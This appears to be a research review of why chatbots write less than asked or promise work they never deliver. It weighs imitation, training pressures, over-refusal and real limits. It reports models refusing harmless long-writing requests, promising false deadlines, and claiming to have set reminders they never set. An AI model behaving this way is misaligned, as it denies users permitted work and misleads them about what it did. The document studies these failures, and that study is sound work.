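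Ian Arawjo, then a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard, tried to reproduce the result and couldn't. In a post that Science Times quotes, he reported failing again with a sample of 240. He added that the lengths didn't follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), so a t-test was not the right test. *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* (van der Watt, 2023) reports that Arawjo then used a test suited to such data and found no difference between the months.

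The objection about the distribution is fairly weak. A t-test requires the averages to be roughly normally distributed, and averages of 477 answers usually are, even when the individual lengths are skewed. The failed replication is more damaging. If Arawjo had 240 answers for each month and the effect was as large as in Lynch's data, he had about a 96% chance of detecting it. If he had 240 in total, the chance was about 74%, and failing to detect the effect would not be surprising. CIO Dive mentions other users who had trouble reproducing the result.

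Matei Zaharia, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told CIO Dive that the December text used in training might be less detailed than the May text, but that the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Chance alone is hard to reconcile with the probability Lynch reported. More likely, something other than the season differed between his two sets of answers. His post doesn't say whether he alternated the months or ran one after the other. If he ran one after the other, a change on OpenAI's servers could have caused the difference.

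Another possibility is that dates affect answer length but December has no special effect. Two studies from 2026 support this. In one of them, *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) changed only the date in the hidden text of six open models, with randomness switched off so that nothing else could alter the answers. Between two ordinary dates from 2024 to 2026, answer length changed by 5% to 27% on average, depending on the model. That figure counts increases and decreases alike, so it isn't directly comparable with Lynch's gap between averages, but it does show that length is sensitive to dates in general. Lynch used one prompt and two dates. To single out December, he would have needed to test the other ten months and many more tasks.

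Zahran and colleagues found no date pattern common to all the models. The year mattered most for two of the models and the month for the two Llama models. One of those, the small Llama-3.2-3B, reacted most strongly to dates in mid-December and January. This doesn't confirm the winter-break idea, because they measured how much the output changed, not whether it got shorter.

In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing for a seasonal slump. They ran nine models on multiple-choice questions with every date in 2024. Accuracy varied with the date but showed no trend over the year, with a median correlation of 0.02. A trend line could miss a dip confined to one month, so their comparison between models is more informative. If models had all learned from human text to do worse in December, their scores should have fallen together, but a given date moved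 two models in the same direction 51% of the time, about what chance would produce. They measured accuracy and not answer length, so they could have missed a purely stylistic December effect. They also found that rewording the system prompt changed one model's accuracy about as much as changing the date did, which suggests that a new date mostly acts like any other small change to the prompt.

Lynch's result would have given the imitation view little support even if it had held up. A 10,000-word story cut by 4.9% would still have more than 9,500 words, while the complaints of 2023 were about programs with whole parts missing. Those complaints also began in November, not December. Shorter code in December need not come from idleness, since people post many short solutions online that month to Advent of Code, an annual series of programming puzzles. A test on fiction that covered all twelve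 months and counted promises and excuses as well as characters would be more relevant than any date test so far.

### How long models expect to take

A chatbot that asks for two weeks is estimating its own working time, and if it imitates people, it should give the estimate a person would give. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked four models how long each of 68 tasks would take them, then timed them doing the tasks. The tasks included programming, summaries, essays, haiku and short stories, and took from 1 to 90 seconds.

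| Model | Typical (median) estimate, as a multiple of the real time | Correlation between estimate and real time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.11 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 3.60 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.78 | 0.18 (not significant) |
| OLMo3-7B | 0.55 | −0.06 (not significant) |

The two OpenAI models estimated that they would take several times longer than they did, while the two small open models tended to underestimate their time. Garikaparthi explains the overestimates much as the imitation view would: the models' training text describes how long tasks take people but contains nothing about the models' own speed, which depends on hardware and network traffic they have no access to. Other results in the study fit this explanation. In 11 pairs of tasks where the one that looked harder was quicker, GPT-5 correctly picked the slower task only twice, apparently because it judged by how difficult the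 tasks sounded. When the researcher set GPT-5 to reason for longer before answering, its overestimate shrank from 7.8 times to 3.8 times, largely because the tasks then took longer.

The models' estimates were no more accurate after they had finished a task. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that had taken 8. On longer jobs with several steps, it underestimated, giving "30 seconds" for runs that had lasted ten minutes. A model that can't track elapsed time will readily produce phrases like "another hour or two", which Chapman was repeatedly told about his proofreading.

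The study supports the claim that a model's statements about its own working time don't come from observing its work. It is weaker evidence that they come from human schedules. One of the harder tasks was to write a working program for matching text patterns, which nobody does in a couple of minutes, so a model that gave true human times would have been wrong by a factor of hundreds instead of six. The question probably lowered the estimates by asking for seconds and offering "30 seconds" and "2 minutes" as sample answers. A model that roughly repeated those samples would overestimate quick tasks and underestimate slow ones, as OLMo3-7B did. Its estimates ranged from nearly double the real time on easy tasks to about 40% of it on the hardest.

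Two weeks is a far larger error. If ChatGPT could have produced a complete but poor screenplay in five minutes, its estimate was about 4,000 times too long. The estimates that users received in real conversations look much more human than those in the experiment. The two to three hours that ChatGPT gave TechRadar's editor is about what a careful person would need to type out 250 table entries, and two to four weeks is fast but possible for the first draft of a script. This resemblance favours imitation more than the measured ratios do, though it rests on a handful of anecdotes. An experiment could test it by leaving out the sample answers and asking a model how long a screenplay would take a professional, a beginner and the model itself. If the model's estimate for itself stayed close to the one for the professional, it would be repeating a human schedule.

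## The view that training teaches models to keep answers short

Training may explain the very short "novel" that Claude first gave Corn more simply than imitation does. Post-training shows a model many finished answers and then rewards some of the model's own. If nearly all of these answers are short, the model learns to end its answers early. On this view, a 1,400-word lighthouse story is the result of a trained habit, like chatbots' frequent use of bullet points.

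### The longest example

The most direct evidence comes from *LongWriter* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which asked eight models for texts of 1,000 to 30,000 words, such as a history of the Roman Empire. None wrote much more than 2,000 words. The researchers had set high output limits and checked that no answer reached them, so the models had ended their answers themselves by producing an end token. A text of 2,000 words is about 2,700 tokens, which is below even GPT-4 Turbo's limit of 4,096.

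The researchers suspected that models learn to keep answers short from the example answers used in training. To test this, they took the small model GLM-4-9B, before any post-training, and trained it three times on 180,000 example conversations, each time leaving out answers above a different length. Then they asked the three models for texts of up to 4,000 words.

| Longest example answer allowed | Share of the examples kept | Longest answer the trained model wrote |
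|---|---|---|
| 500 words | 72% | about 600 words |
| 1,000 words | 98% | about 900 words |
| 2,000 words | 99.9% | about 1,800 words |

All three models had the same pretraining, which included documents far longer than 2,000 words, so pretraining can't account for the difference. The second and third sets of examples differ by only about 3,400 answers (1.9%), and adding those answers doubled the length the model could reach.

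A typical example article has an introduction, a paragraph under each of five headings, and a conclusion, followed by the end token. A model that has learned this form may use it for a 10,000-word request too, because it probably doesn't count words. Once it has written a conclusion, the end token is by far the most likely continuation.

Only 0.1% of the training examples were longer than 2,000 words, but Bai and colleagues found that more than 1% of requests in a public log of ChatGPT conversations explicitly asked for more than that. They also point out that developers often train new models on answers from existing ones. The new models then learn the same length limit, which could have spread through the industry without any company choosing it.

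### Training on long answers

If short examples cause the ceiling, long ones should raise it. To get long examples, the researchers had GPT-4o plan each text and write it one paragraph at a time. This produced 6,000 answers, mostly 2,000 to 10,000 words long, which they mixed with the original 180,000 examples. After training on the mixture, GLM-4-9B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B could write between 10,000 and 20,000 words in one answer. The new ceiling was again roughly the length at which examples became rare, since fewer than 100 of them had 20,000 words or more.

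Bai and colleagues also scored how closely the length of an answer matched the request. An exact match gets 100, half the requested length gets 50, and a third or less gets 0. On requests for 4,000 to 20,000 words, GPT-4o scored 5.6 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 26.0. GLM-4-9B scored 0 after training on the ordinary examples alone and 80.3 after training on the mixture. Its scores on requests for under 500 words were nearly the same, 83.8 and 83.9, so it had learned to write long texts on request without padding short ones.

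The quality of the long texts is less certain. GPT-4o graded them for qualities such as accuracy, coherence and reading experience. On the longest requests, it gave the retrained GLM model 77.3 out of 100 and its own, much shorter answers 85.3. But GPT-4o can hardly verify a 10,000-word history by reading it, and it may favour its own writing. The researchers also showed that other models found the later parts of these texts easier to predict than the earlier parts, which they took as a sign of coherence. Repetition would also make the later parts easier to predict, and the researchers had noticed that texts written paragraph by paragraph sometimes repeated or summarised earlier material. Only 31 of the 120 test requests were for literature or creative writing, so the scores are weak evidence of whether a plot would stay coherent for 20,000 words.

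Another experiment by Bai and colleagues shows that training on long examples isn't always enough. They took long texts from pretraining data, many of them web pages, and used a model to write a request that each text could have answered. They added 6,000 of these pairs to the ordinary examples in place of the long answers from GPT-4o. The trained model still scored 0 on the longest requests, which they blame on messy web text and on generated requests that didn't resemble what users ask. The limit on length therefore doesn't depend only on the longest example. The model seems to learn which lengths go with which kinds of request.

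This result also counts slightly against the imitation view, according to which models stall because requests for long texts rarely appear in the same document as the texts themselves. Training on 6,000 pairs of requests and long texts did not make the answers longer. The test is rough, though, because the texts were web pages rather than novels and the pairs were added in post-training.

Even good long examples can have too little influence. Some training software averages its corrections within each answer, so that every answer counts equally. A token in a 10,000-token story then has one-fiftieth the weight of a token in a 200-token reply. This includes the token that marks the end of an answer, so the model learns more from where the short reply stopped than from where the story did. The researchers found that this method gave worse results on long tasks, and they weighted all tokens equally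 instead.

### How an early ending can earn more reward

Rewards can shorten answers even when nobody intends to discourage long stories. Suppose a model writes the lighthouse story many times and a scoring system rates each attempt out of ten. A neat story of 1,500 tokens gets 7.0. A story of 13,000 tokens gets 8.0 because it is what the user asked for, even though its middle is weak. To save computing power, the developer also subtracts 0.1 points per 1,000 tokens. The short story then scores 6.85 and the long one 6.7, so training makes the short one more likely.

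The long story would have scored higher with any penalty below about 0.087 points per 1,000 tokens, so a tiny change to the penalty, which users never see, can reverse what the model learns. Graders who prefer concise answers have the same effect as an explicit penalty. If they took more than a point off the long story because it dragged, it would lose on their scores alone.

The effect on length can be much larger than the difference in reward. In the earlier example with 40 places to stop, a 5% chance of stopping at each meant that about 13% of stories continued past all 40. That share would fall to 1.5% if training raised the chance to 10%, and rise to about 45% if training lowered it to 2%.

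A length cap during training could also teach a model to stop early. Suppose the developer cuts off every training answer at 4,000 tokens, and graders give low scores to stories that break off mid-sentence. Ending at 3,000 tokens is then safest, and the model may keep doing so after the company raises the limit for its customers. This is a guess, since the leading companies don't publish their scoring systems in that detail.

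Rewards can lengthen answers too, but only if the model sometimes produces a long one. If one attempt in 100 reaches full length and the software compares four attempts per request, about 96% of comparisons will have no full-length story to reward. It therefore helps to train on long examples first, as Bai and colleagues did. They then had the retrained GLM model write four answers to each of about 4,000 long requests, and scored them on quality and on how closely they matched the requested length. They used these scores to train the model further with direct preference optimization, which makes the better answer in a pair more probable relative to the worse one. On the longest requests, the length score rose from 80.3 to 90.3. Human judges preferred the new version to the old one in 58% of comparisons and rated it about level with GPT-4o.

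### Graders who prefer longer answers

Chatbots are at least as well known for writing too much as for writing too little. When people compare two answers to an ordinary question, they often pick the longer one because it covers more points and looks more thorough. A scoring model trained on these choices will tend to favor longer answers too, and training a chatbot to score well makes its answers longer.

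Several recent documents suggest that models still tend toward long answers. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* warns programmers that the model's replies are longer by default than those of earlier Opus models, and that the reports and other files it writes are often longer too. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* says GPT-6 Astra tends to give detailed answers. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* says a May 2026 update to GPT-5.5 Instant produced fewer overly long responses. OpenAI would have had little need for that update if training always made answers shorter.

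OpenAI's newest model has moved the other way, toward shorter answers. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* quotes OpenAI's description of the model as "more concise and direct by default than earlier models". OpenAI suggests that developers reconsider old instructions such as "be concise", and warns that the model may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear. That fits the complaint from Every's staff that the model stopped too soon, but OpenAI hasn't said whether a reward for concise answers caused this behavior.

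The two pressures probably affect answers of different lengths. A grader can easily compare 150 words with 300 and prefer the fuller answer. A 10,000-word story takes about 40 minutes to read, so few graders are likely to compare two of them properly. Their preference for longer answers then teaches the model to add another paragraph, but not another twenty chapters. This would explain why the same chatbot can write too much about a pasta recipe and only a tenth of a requested novel.

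Length penalties should have the most effect where extra text doesn't raise the score, as when a maths answer is automatically marked right or wrong, or where the developer wants a faster chatbot. For long fiction, the example answers used in training probably matter more than either kind of reward, because a model trained without long examples will write few long stories that could be rewarded.

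### OpenAI's written rules

Companies also write down how they want their models to behave, and these rules can guide both the example answers and the scoring. In the October 2025 version of its rules, called the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) told its models to take on laborious tasks "without complaint or hesitation" and generally to comply with a request even if it required a long response. In one example, a user asks for a list of every week from 27 November 2023 to 4 May 2024, and a model breaks the rule if it declines and recommends a date calculator. The dates begin during the first wave of complaints about a lazy GPT-4, so the example may be related to those complaints.

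In another example, the limit is real because the user wants changes throughout a computer program longer than the 1,024 tokens the model can write in one answer. OpenAI wants the model to explain the limit, deliver the first part and invite the user to write "continue". It lists three violations: refusing because the output is too long, abridging the program, and running out of tokens mid-message. By this standard, Cicin-Sain should have received the opening scenes of his screenplay in the first reply, with an offer to continue.

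The same passage also gives reasons to keep answers short. OpenAI warns that redundant text wastes the user's time and the developer's money, and says that answers should not run into the output limit. A grader applying this passage to a long story would have to decide whether the middle chapters were redundant. The passage is only a guideline, the weakest level of instruction in the document, so the context of a conversation can override it.

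OpenAI describes the Model Spec as a target for training and evaluation, so a rule in it doesn't guarantee the behaviour. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-4o complied with the document 72% of the time overall, and GPT-5 Thinking 89%. The company didn't give a separate figure for length.

OpenAI has since revised the document. In August 2026 it added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", which, judging by its title, seems relevant to a chatbot that promises work it can't do. On 29 October it published a larger revision. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI removed most of the detailed style guidance, arguing that the form of an answer should adapt to each user's preferences. The rule on length was among the style guidelines, so OpenAI may have removed it too.

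That would not necessarily make it more acceptable to write less than the user requested. OpenAI now treats faithfulness to what people intend as the basis of its whole Model Spec, and someone who asks for 10,000 words has clearly stated the length they want. Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged them similar in philosophy and practice.

### Effort, verbosity and caps

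After training, providers and programmers can still change how much a model writes. Anthropic offers five levels of effort, a setting that influences how many tokens Claude uses. Anthropic's *Effort* gives "high" as the default for most models and "medium" for Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. On Claude Fable 5.2, the setting mainly controls how much the model reasons before replying and barely changes the length of replies, so it is unlikely to explain a missing chapter. Anthropic advises programmers who want longer or shorter replies to ask for them in the prompt.

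Haiku 5.5 is a partial exception. Anthropic warns that when it works as an agent from long instructions, it is more likely at low effort to skip a search or a check, or to stop early. A user would reasonably call that laziness, although the programmer chose the effort setting.

Token caps can shorten an answer more abruptly. On Claude, the cap covers the model's reasoning as well as the text the user sees. Anthropic's sample code for Opus 5.5 sets it at 4,096 tokens. If a programmer copied that figure into a story-writing app and the model used 1,500 tokens to plan, the story would break off after about 1,950 words, even though the model can write far more.

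OpenAI's equivalent setting for length is called verbosity. On its help page for the GPT-5 models, OpenAI lists low, medium and high levels, with medium as the default, and explains that the setting influences detail but isn't a hard limit. Programmers can also cap an answer's length by setting a maximum number of tokens, but they can't set a minimum, so they can only ask for a long answer.

Providers sometimes change such settings for everyone. In January 2026, OpenAI reduced the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spent reasoning at the two lower levels in ChatGPT, because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. It also reduced the "Extended" level by mistake, so people who had chosen extra reasoning got less of it until OpenAI restored the level in early February. The change affected reasoning, not the length of answers, but it shows that a chatbot can do less work without new training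 or any decision to make it lazy.

OpenAI's guide also suggests wording for programmers who find that GPT-6 Astra stops too early. One instruction tells the model not to stop at proposing a plan or offering to continue, and not to settle for a partial solution "to save time, effort or tokens". OpenAI explains that it designed the model to ask questions when the answer could materially change the result, which can make it stop when the user expected it to carry on. This explanation doesn't involve the model saving itself trouble, though the suggested instruction makes it sound that way.

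### Short stories and false deadlines

This view explains short delivery well, because it predicts a complete text with a proper ending, about as long as the example answers and without any sign of guilt. It also explains why the maximum length could rise so quickly once developers had better examples. Claude's first attempt for Corn was three times as long as what 2024 models could usually produce, and its second was far longer.

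This view has more trouble explaining why a model would answer a request for a 1,000-page novel with one line. If the model had only learned to stop at 2,000 words, it should write about 2,000 words however much the user asked for. Instead, Bai and colleagues found that average length fell once requests went beyond 10,000 words because the models refused more often, and a habit of writing short articles doesn't explain those refusals.

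This view is weakest at explaining promised deadlines. "I'll have the script ready in two weeks" and "I can't write a whole script in one answer" are about equally long, so a penalty on length would treat them alike. Cicin-Sain's first ten pages would have taken more tokens than either sentence, which may be why ChatGPT didn't write them at first, but that doesn't explain why it named a date instead of plainly refusing. It also doesn't explain why the novelist on OpenAI's forum received long apologies for two days, since an empty file with a one-line note would have been shorter.

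Graders who prefer a promise to a refusal could still have encouraged the false deadlines, especially if they saw only one reply and couldn't tell that the script never arrived. Developers could test this by having graders read the whole conversation. But even if graders did encourage the deadlines, they would have been rewarding the model for pleasing them, and it would have had to make a promise before they could reward it. Human writing is the most obvious place for it to have learned to do that.

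## The view that the model is wrongly refusing

Over-refusal may explain why the models that Bai and colleagues tested declined the longest requests more often. Developers train chatbots to decline harmful requests, such as those for help with fraud. A model could overgeneralize from this training and decline anything that looks difficult, with the same apology.

The usual wording of refusals makes this mistake plausible. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) examined 144 replies in which GPT-4o refused without giving a reason, and 72% of them consisted of the same sentence, "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request." The sentence doesn't mention harm, so it would work equally well as a reply to a request for a 10,000-word story.

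### What LIFEBench counted

*LIFEBENCH* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports the fullest measurements. It tested 26 models on 360 tasks in question answering, summarising, reasoning and creative writing. Each task had ten target lengths, from 16 to 8,192 words, and three versions of each length instruction (exactly, at most and at least), which made 10,800 requests. Half of the tasks were in Chinese, with length counted in characters.

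Some models tried to write a long text and fell short. Others used what Zhang and colleagues call "lazy strategies". They divide these into direct refusal and refusal with an attempt. In a direct refusal, the model writes almost none of the text. OpenAI's o3-mini replied, "I'm sorry, but I won't be able to produce an output that long." GPT-4o wrote that an 8,192-word script went beyond "the practical scope of this platform" and offered to brainstorm instead.

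In a refusal with an attempt, the model declines to write the whole text but delivers part of it. OpenAI's o1-mini wrote that the requested story exceeded "the capacity of a single response", then began it. DeepSeek-R1 cited platform limitations and supplied an outline with sample chapters.

| Requested length | Refusals of either kind, when the request gave an exact length |
|---|---|
| Up to 1,024 words | Almost none |
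| 2,048 words | A few, all with an attempt |
| 4,096 words | Under 5% for most models, more for o1-mini |
| 8,192 words | Over 10% on average, near 50% for o1-mini and o3-mini |

At 8,192 words, o3-mini mostly refused directly, while o1-mini usually wrote something. DeepSeek-R1 and the small model Qwen2.5-7B also refused much more often at that length. Meta's Llama models refused least.

### A story that contains "I'm sorry"

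Zhang and colleagues found the refusals by searching for fixed phrases. Their English list has 17, including "I'm sorry", "I apologize", "a single response" and "platform limitations". They counted an answer containing any listed phrase as a direct refusal if it had fewer than 100 words, and as a refusal with an attempt if it was longer.

By this rule, a complete 8,192-word story counts as a refusal if one character tells another "I'm sorry". Longer stories contain more dialogue, so such errors should increase with length, just as the reported refusals did. The effect could be noticeable even though the rate for short requests is near zero. That rate is an average over seven lengths with a mean of about 290 words. If 0.3% of those answers contained a listed phrase by accident, about 8% of full 8,192-word answers would too. The real share of errors is probably smaller, because most models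 wrote far less than 8,192 words.

Accidents of this kind can't explain o3-mini's results, because a reply of under 100 words that contains an apology is almost certainly a refusal when the request was for 8,192 words. They can't explain much of o1-mini's rate either. Its English answers to requests for that length averaged only about 1,200 words, so few can have been complete stories with a line of dialogue that was mistaken for a refusal.

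The list also misses refusals. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* reports that the stock refusal is "I can't fulfill that request" for Llama-3.1-8B and "I can't assist with that request" for the larger Llama-3.1-70B. Neither contains a listed phrase, so the Llama models may have refused more often than LIFEBench shows. But the larger model's English answers to the longest requests averaged 79% of the target length, so few of them could have been uncounted refusals unless others ran far over the target.

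Some of the refusals the list does catch are reasonable. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined to write an 8,192-character summary of a Chinese government briefing because a summary should be concise, and a human editor might well have objected for the same reason.

*When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026), a study of questions about images, uses a narrower definition of refusal. It counts an answer as an attempt even if it also contains refusal language. Under that rule, o1-mini's partial stories would no longer count as refusals, but o3-mini's one-line apologies still would.

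He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On Stable Long-Form Generation*, asked several older models for a story in 100 sections, about 20,000 words in all. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 176 words over five attempts, with hardly any variation. It may have refused and attached a sample, or it may have written a very short story. Their measurements of length can't distinguish the two.

### Was safety training responsible?

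Zhang and colleagues find o3-mini's refusals paradoxical, because it followed length instructions better than any other model they tested. When they asked for 4,096 words in English, it overshot by 4% on average. At 8,192 words it fell 80% short, although its output limit allowed more. They infer that it was able to write the longer text, and that the refusals are probably a by-product of safety training, since a long text harms nobody.

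The inference about ability is fairly good. Across both languages, o3-mini's answers to the longest requests averaged about 37% of the requested length. If half of those answers were one-line refusals, the rest must have averaged about 73%. So the model seems to have refused some requests while coming reasonably close on others of the same length, though this doesn't show that it could have met every request it refused.

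The inference about safety training is much weaker. Anthropic also trains its models to decline harmful requests, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when set to reason before answering, wrote 73% of the longest target length in English and 98% in Chinese. Safety training alone evidently doesn't produce the refusals. OpenAI's models may differ from the others in their example answers, their scoring systems or any penalties on length, and a comparison between companies can't show which of these matters. Zhang and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have deliberately trained its models to decline very long requests, which would make the refusals a policy about length rather than a side effect of safety training. They also found some refusals in base models, which have had no safety training.

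Models may also have learned to decline long texts from examples of chatbots admitting what they can't do. Developers want chatbots to do this, as well as to decline what they shouldn't do. In *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024), von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues collected 8,650 refusals from public datasets used in post-training and found both kinds. The "cannot" refusals included models declining because they lacked a skill or couldn't produce images. A model could learn from such examples to say that a long text is more than it can write, without mistaking the request for a harmful one.

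The claim that a chatbot can't fit 10,000 words into one answer was true of GPT-4 Turbo. A newer model trained on older models' replies could repeat it long after the limit was gone. More than half of the refusals that von Recum and colleagues collected came from a public log of chats with earlier models.

The wording of a refusal does not reliably show which kind of training produced it. When four people independently labelled 501 of the collected refusals, all four agreed on a single category for only 27% of them, partly because many refusals gave no clear reason. The researchers deliberately picked unusual examples, so agreement on typical ones would probably be higher.

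A controlled experiment would be more informative than another comparison between companies. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes a training method that rewards a model for answering harmless requests usefully and for not refusing them. Researchers could train a model this way on short requests only, then ask it for 8,192-word stories. If it refused fewer of these stories than before training, that would support the over-refusal view. If it refused fewer short requests but just as many long ones, the long refusals would need another explanation.

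### Refusals in current models

LIFEBench tested only models from 2025 or earlier. The usual tests of over-refusal can't update its results, because they use harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer program, and don't vary the length of the answer.

A repeat of LIFEBench would also need a better way to spot refusals. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) compared searching for opening refusal phrases with judging each whole answer. The search gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, compared with 20.9% from judging whole answers, because the model often opened with a refusal and then answered. The search gave Claude Opus 5 a rate of 7.0%, compared with 11.5%, because that model refused more conversationally. On one set of harmless but tricky requests, about three-quarters of Opus 5's refusals came from a separate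 safety classifier that blocked the request.

The best recent evidence on longer answers is indirect. *MA-Bench* (2026) had 14 current models write 480 planning documents, with averages from about 1,700 to 4,700 words per model. It recorded only nine refusals, all by Claude Fable 5.1 and all ending in a content filter. No other model wrote fewer than 1,458 words, so none of them can have replied with just a two-line apology. But most of these documents were no longer than the texts that older models rarely refused to write. Corn's 48,000-word novel shows that a current chatbot can accept a much longer task, but it is a single case.

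Classifiers could also make long requests more likely to be refused, because a 10,000-word thriller contains many more passages that a filter might flag than a short scene does. *GlobeBench* (2026), a test of how well models simulate environments in text, recorded 3,696 refusals, all from four Claude models and mostly triggered by safeguards against hacking. Two of these models refused more often when the answer depended on something far back in a long record. The contents of those records may explain the extra refusals, since the test didn't vary length alone. A classifier would also typically stop an answer with a refusal label, whereas the chatbots in LIFEBench wrote out their own reasons.

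A long input can make a model refuse a harmless request that it would answer in a shorter input. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) put questions with false premises into texts of different lengths. Claude Haiku refused none of them at 2,000 tokens and 89.6% at 128,000. The questions needed only short answers, so the amount of writing required can't explain the refusals.

Over-refusal can explain why a chatbot says no outright, as users reported in 2023 and again with GPT-6.2 Astra. It doesn't explain the false waits well. If ChatGPT had refused, Cicin-Sain would have known on the first day that no screenplay was coming, but it accepted the job and agreed to a deadline.

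### Looking for a shared mechanism

If a model declines long stories because of its safety training, its internal activity when it declines them should have something in common with its activity when it refuses harmful requests. Researchers look for this by recording the model's activity on requests it refuses and on similar requests it answers. The average difference between the two is called a direction. Adding it to the model's activity usually makes the model refuse more, and removing it can make the model refuse less.

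No such study has yet compared safety refusals with refusals over length, but two have compared safety refusals with other kinds. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used 213 sets of closely matched requests to compare refusals over harm with refusals over missing knowledge. In small models from three companies, the internal directions for the two kinds of refusal had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.79, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. In the Llama model, the shared part made words like "sorry" and "regret" more likely. Signals specific to each kind of refusal appeared mainly in the last stages of processing, so Son and colleagues suggest that a model's processing first settles on a refusal and then on the grounds for it. If long requests work the same way, "platform limitations" could be a reason the model supplies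 after it is already set to refuse.

Their training experiments also show that refusal can spread beyond the requests models were trained to refuse. When they trained models to refuse harmful requests and then unanswerable questions, the models became substantially worse at ordinary tasks. Reversing the order largely avoided this.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared more kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests beyond the model's abilities. The other kinds had different directions from safety refusals, but all of them shared a common core. Removing the safety direction left some of the other refusals in place, so they weren't just safety refusals in different words. Joad and colleagues also cite *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), which found that models wrongly refused fewer harmless requests when their safety training used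 reasons for refusing instead of stock phrases. That supports the idea that models trained on stock apologies easily start using them on requests where they don't belong.

The missing experiment looks feasible. Son and colleagues studied Qwen2.5-7B, which also refused many of the longest requests in LIFEBench. Researchers could remove its safety direction and ask it again for 8,192 words. If it stopped refusing but still wrote only 1,000 words, refusals would not explain its short answers.

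### Caution about copyright

A model may also decline long fiction because it has learned not to reproduce books. Von Recum and colleagues list intellectual property among the reasons for refusal in their collection and describe a widely used safety test in which 100 of the 510 harmful behaviours concern copyright. A model should refuse a request for the full text of a recent bestseller, but it might wrongly refuse a request for an original novel as well, because both call for many pages of narrative prose.

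Unlike the others, this explanation predicts that the model will be more cautious when a request names an existing book, even if the user wants only 500 words, and will not refuse to write 8,000 words about an invented lighthouse keeper. The LIFEBench refusals quoted above cite length or the platform, not ownership.

Models don't often refuse when asked to repeat existing text. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek with text from Wikipedia articles on social issues and found refusal rates of 1.2% to 3.9%, depending on the model. Some of those refusals were probably more about the sensitive topics than the copying. But Wikipedia's licence allows copying, so models may be more cautious about a copyrighted novel. Cicin-Sain asked for a new story based on his own idea, so copyright is an unlikely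 explanation for his missing screenplay.

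## The view that the limits are real

A chatbot that doesn't finish a long piece of writing may have reached a real limit rather than be putting the work off. A model that hands over 2,000 words of a novel may be unable to write more. A model that promises the rest for tomorrow may have no information about whether it will run tomorrow. Its promise would then be a mistake, like that of a person who promises to do a job on Friday without knowing that they'll be away.

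### Promises from a model that lacks the facts

The same model can run in an ordinary chat window and in an assistant with a scheduler. Tang and colleagues point out that developers tell a model what tools it has but almost never whether it will run again after the turn ends. "I'll send it tomorrow morning" may therefore be a wrong guess about the setup.

To see how often models guess wrong, Tang and colleagues assembled 293 requests for later action: 93 reminders and 50 each of four other kinds (watching for an event, having a person call back, delivering something later, and remembering something for a future chat). They tested these in five setups. One had no tools, another had only basic ones such as a clock and a calculator, and the other three added a scheduler, a memory or a way to pass requests to human staff. In half of the runs, they gave the model a short paragraph about how it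 ran, for example that it could not act between messages, and in the rest they left it to work this out.

Four small open models failed in 45.9% of their replies when they had no tools and no such paragraph. They made an empty commitment in 37.2% of replies and claimed to have already done something, such as setting a reminder, in 8.7%. The failure rate ranged from 35.5% for Alibaba's Qwen3.5 9B to 59.7% for Mistral's Ministral 3 14B. OpenAI's much stronger GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4% of its replies, and usually told the user plainly that it couldn't do the job or explained another way to get it done.

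The requests for later delivery, such as "Send me a summary of this thread tomorrow morning," are the most similar to the missing screenplay. Without tools, the small models failed on 47% of these requests, but on only 18% after reading a few sentences of facts about how they ran. This removed about three-fifths of the failures, so missing information probably causes a large share of promises to deliver work later.

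Ignorance of the limits doesn't cause all of the failures. Over all five kinds of request, the paragraph lowered the failure rate by about 21 percentage points, to 25.0%, so in a quarter of replies the models still promised or claimed something they had just read was impossible. Even without the paragraph, the models correctly declined or told users how to do the job themselves in 41.2% of replies. They had learned somewhere that chatbots can't do these things, but they applied that knowledge unreliably. ChatGPT showed the same pattern with TechRadar's editor when it explained on the second day that it couldn't work after a turn had ended.

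The promises don't look like attempts to avoid work. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B failed in half of its replies when it had no tools, but when it had a scheduler, it called it in 77% of its replies, compared with 45% to 49% for the other three small models. A model that made promises to avoid work would be unlikely to call the scheduler most often. Llama seems to agree to requests by default, whether or not it has the means to carry them out.

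The model's role also matters. When the small models acted as customer support agents for an energy company, still without tools, they failed less often, in 30.6% of replies. But in 27.3% of their promises, they said a colleague or team would act, compared with 1.3% for the ordinary assistant. Real limits can't explain this difference, because the models had the same abilities in both roles. A simpler explanation is that models copy what people in each role tend to say.

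### What it costs to stop the promises

Tang and colleagues compared three fixes. The first was the paragraph of facts. The second was a set of instructions that told the model never to promise a later action unless it had just used a tool to arrange it. The third was an automatic checker that read each finished reply and had the model rewrite any that failed. The table gives the results for the small models in the ordinary assistant role. The over-refusal rates cover only requests the setup could have served.

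| Fix | Failures without tools | Failures with a scheduler | Over-refusal with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9% | 14.8% | 6.9% |
| Facts about the setup | 25.0% | 14.7% | 8.8% |
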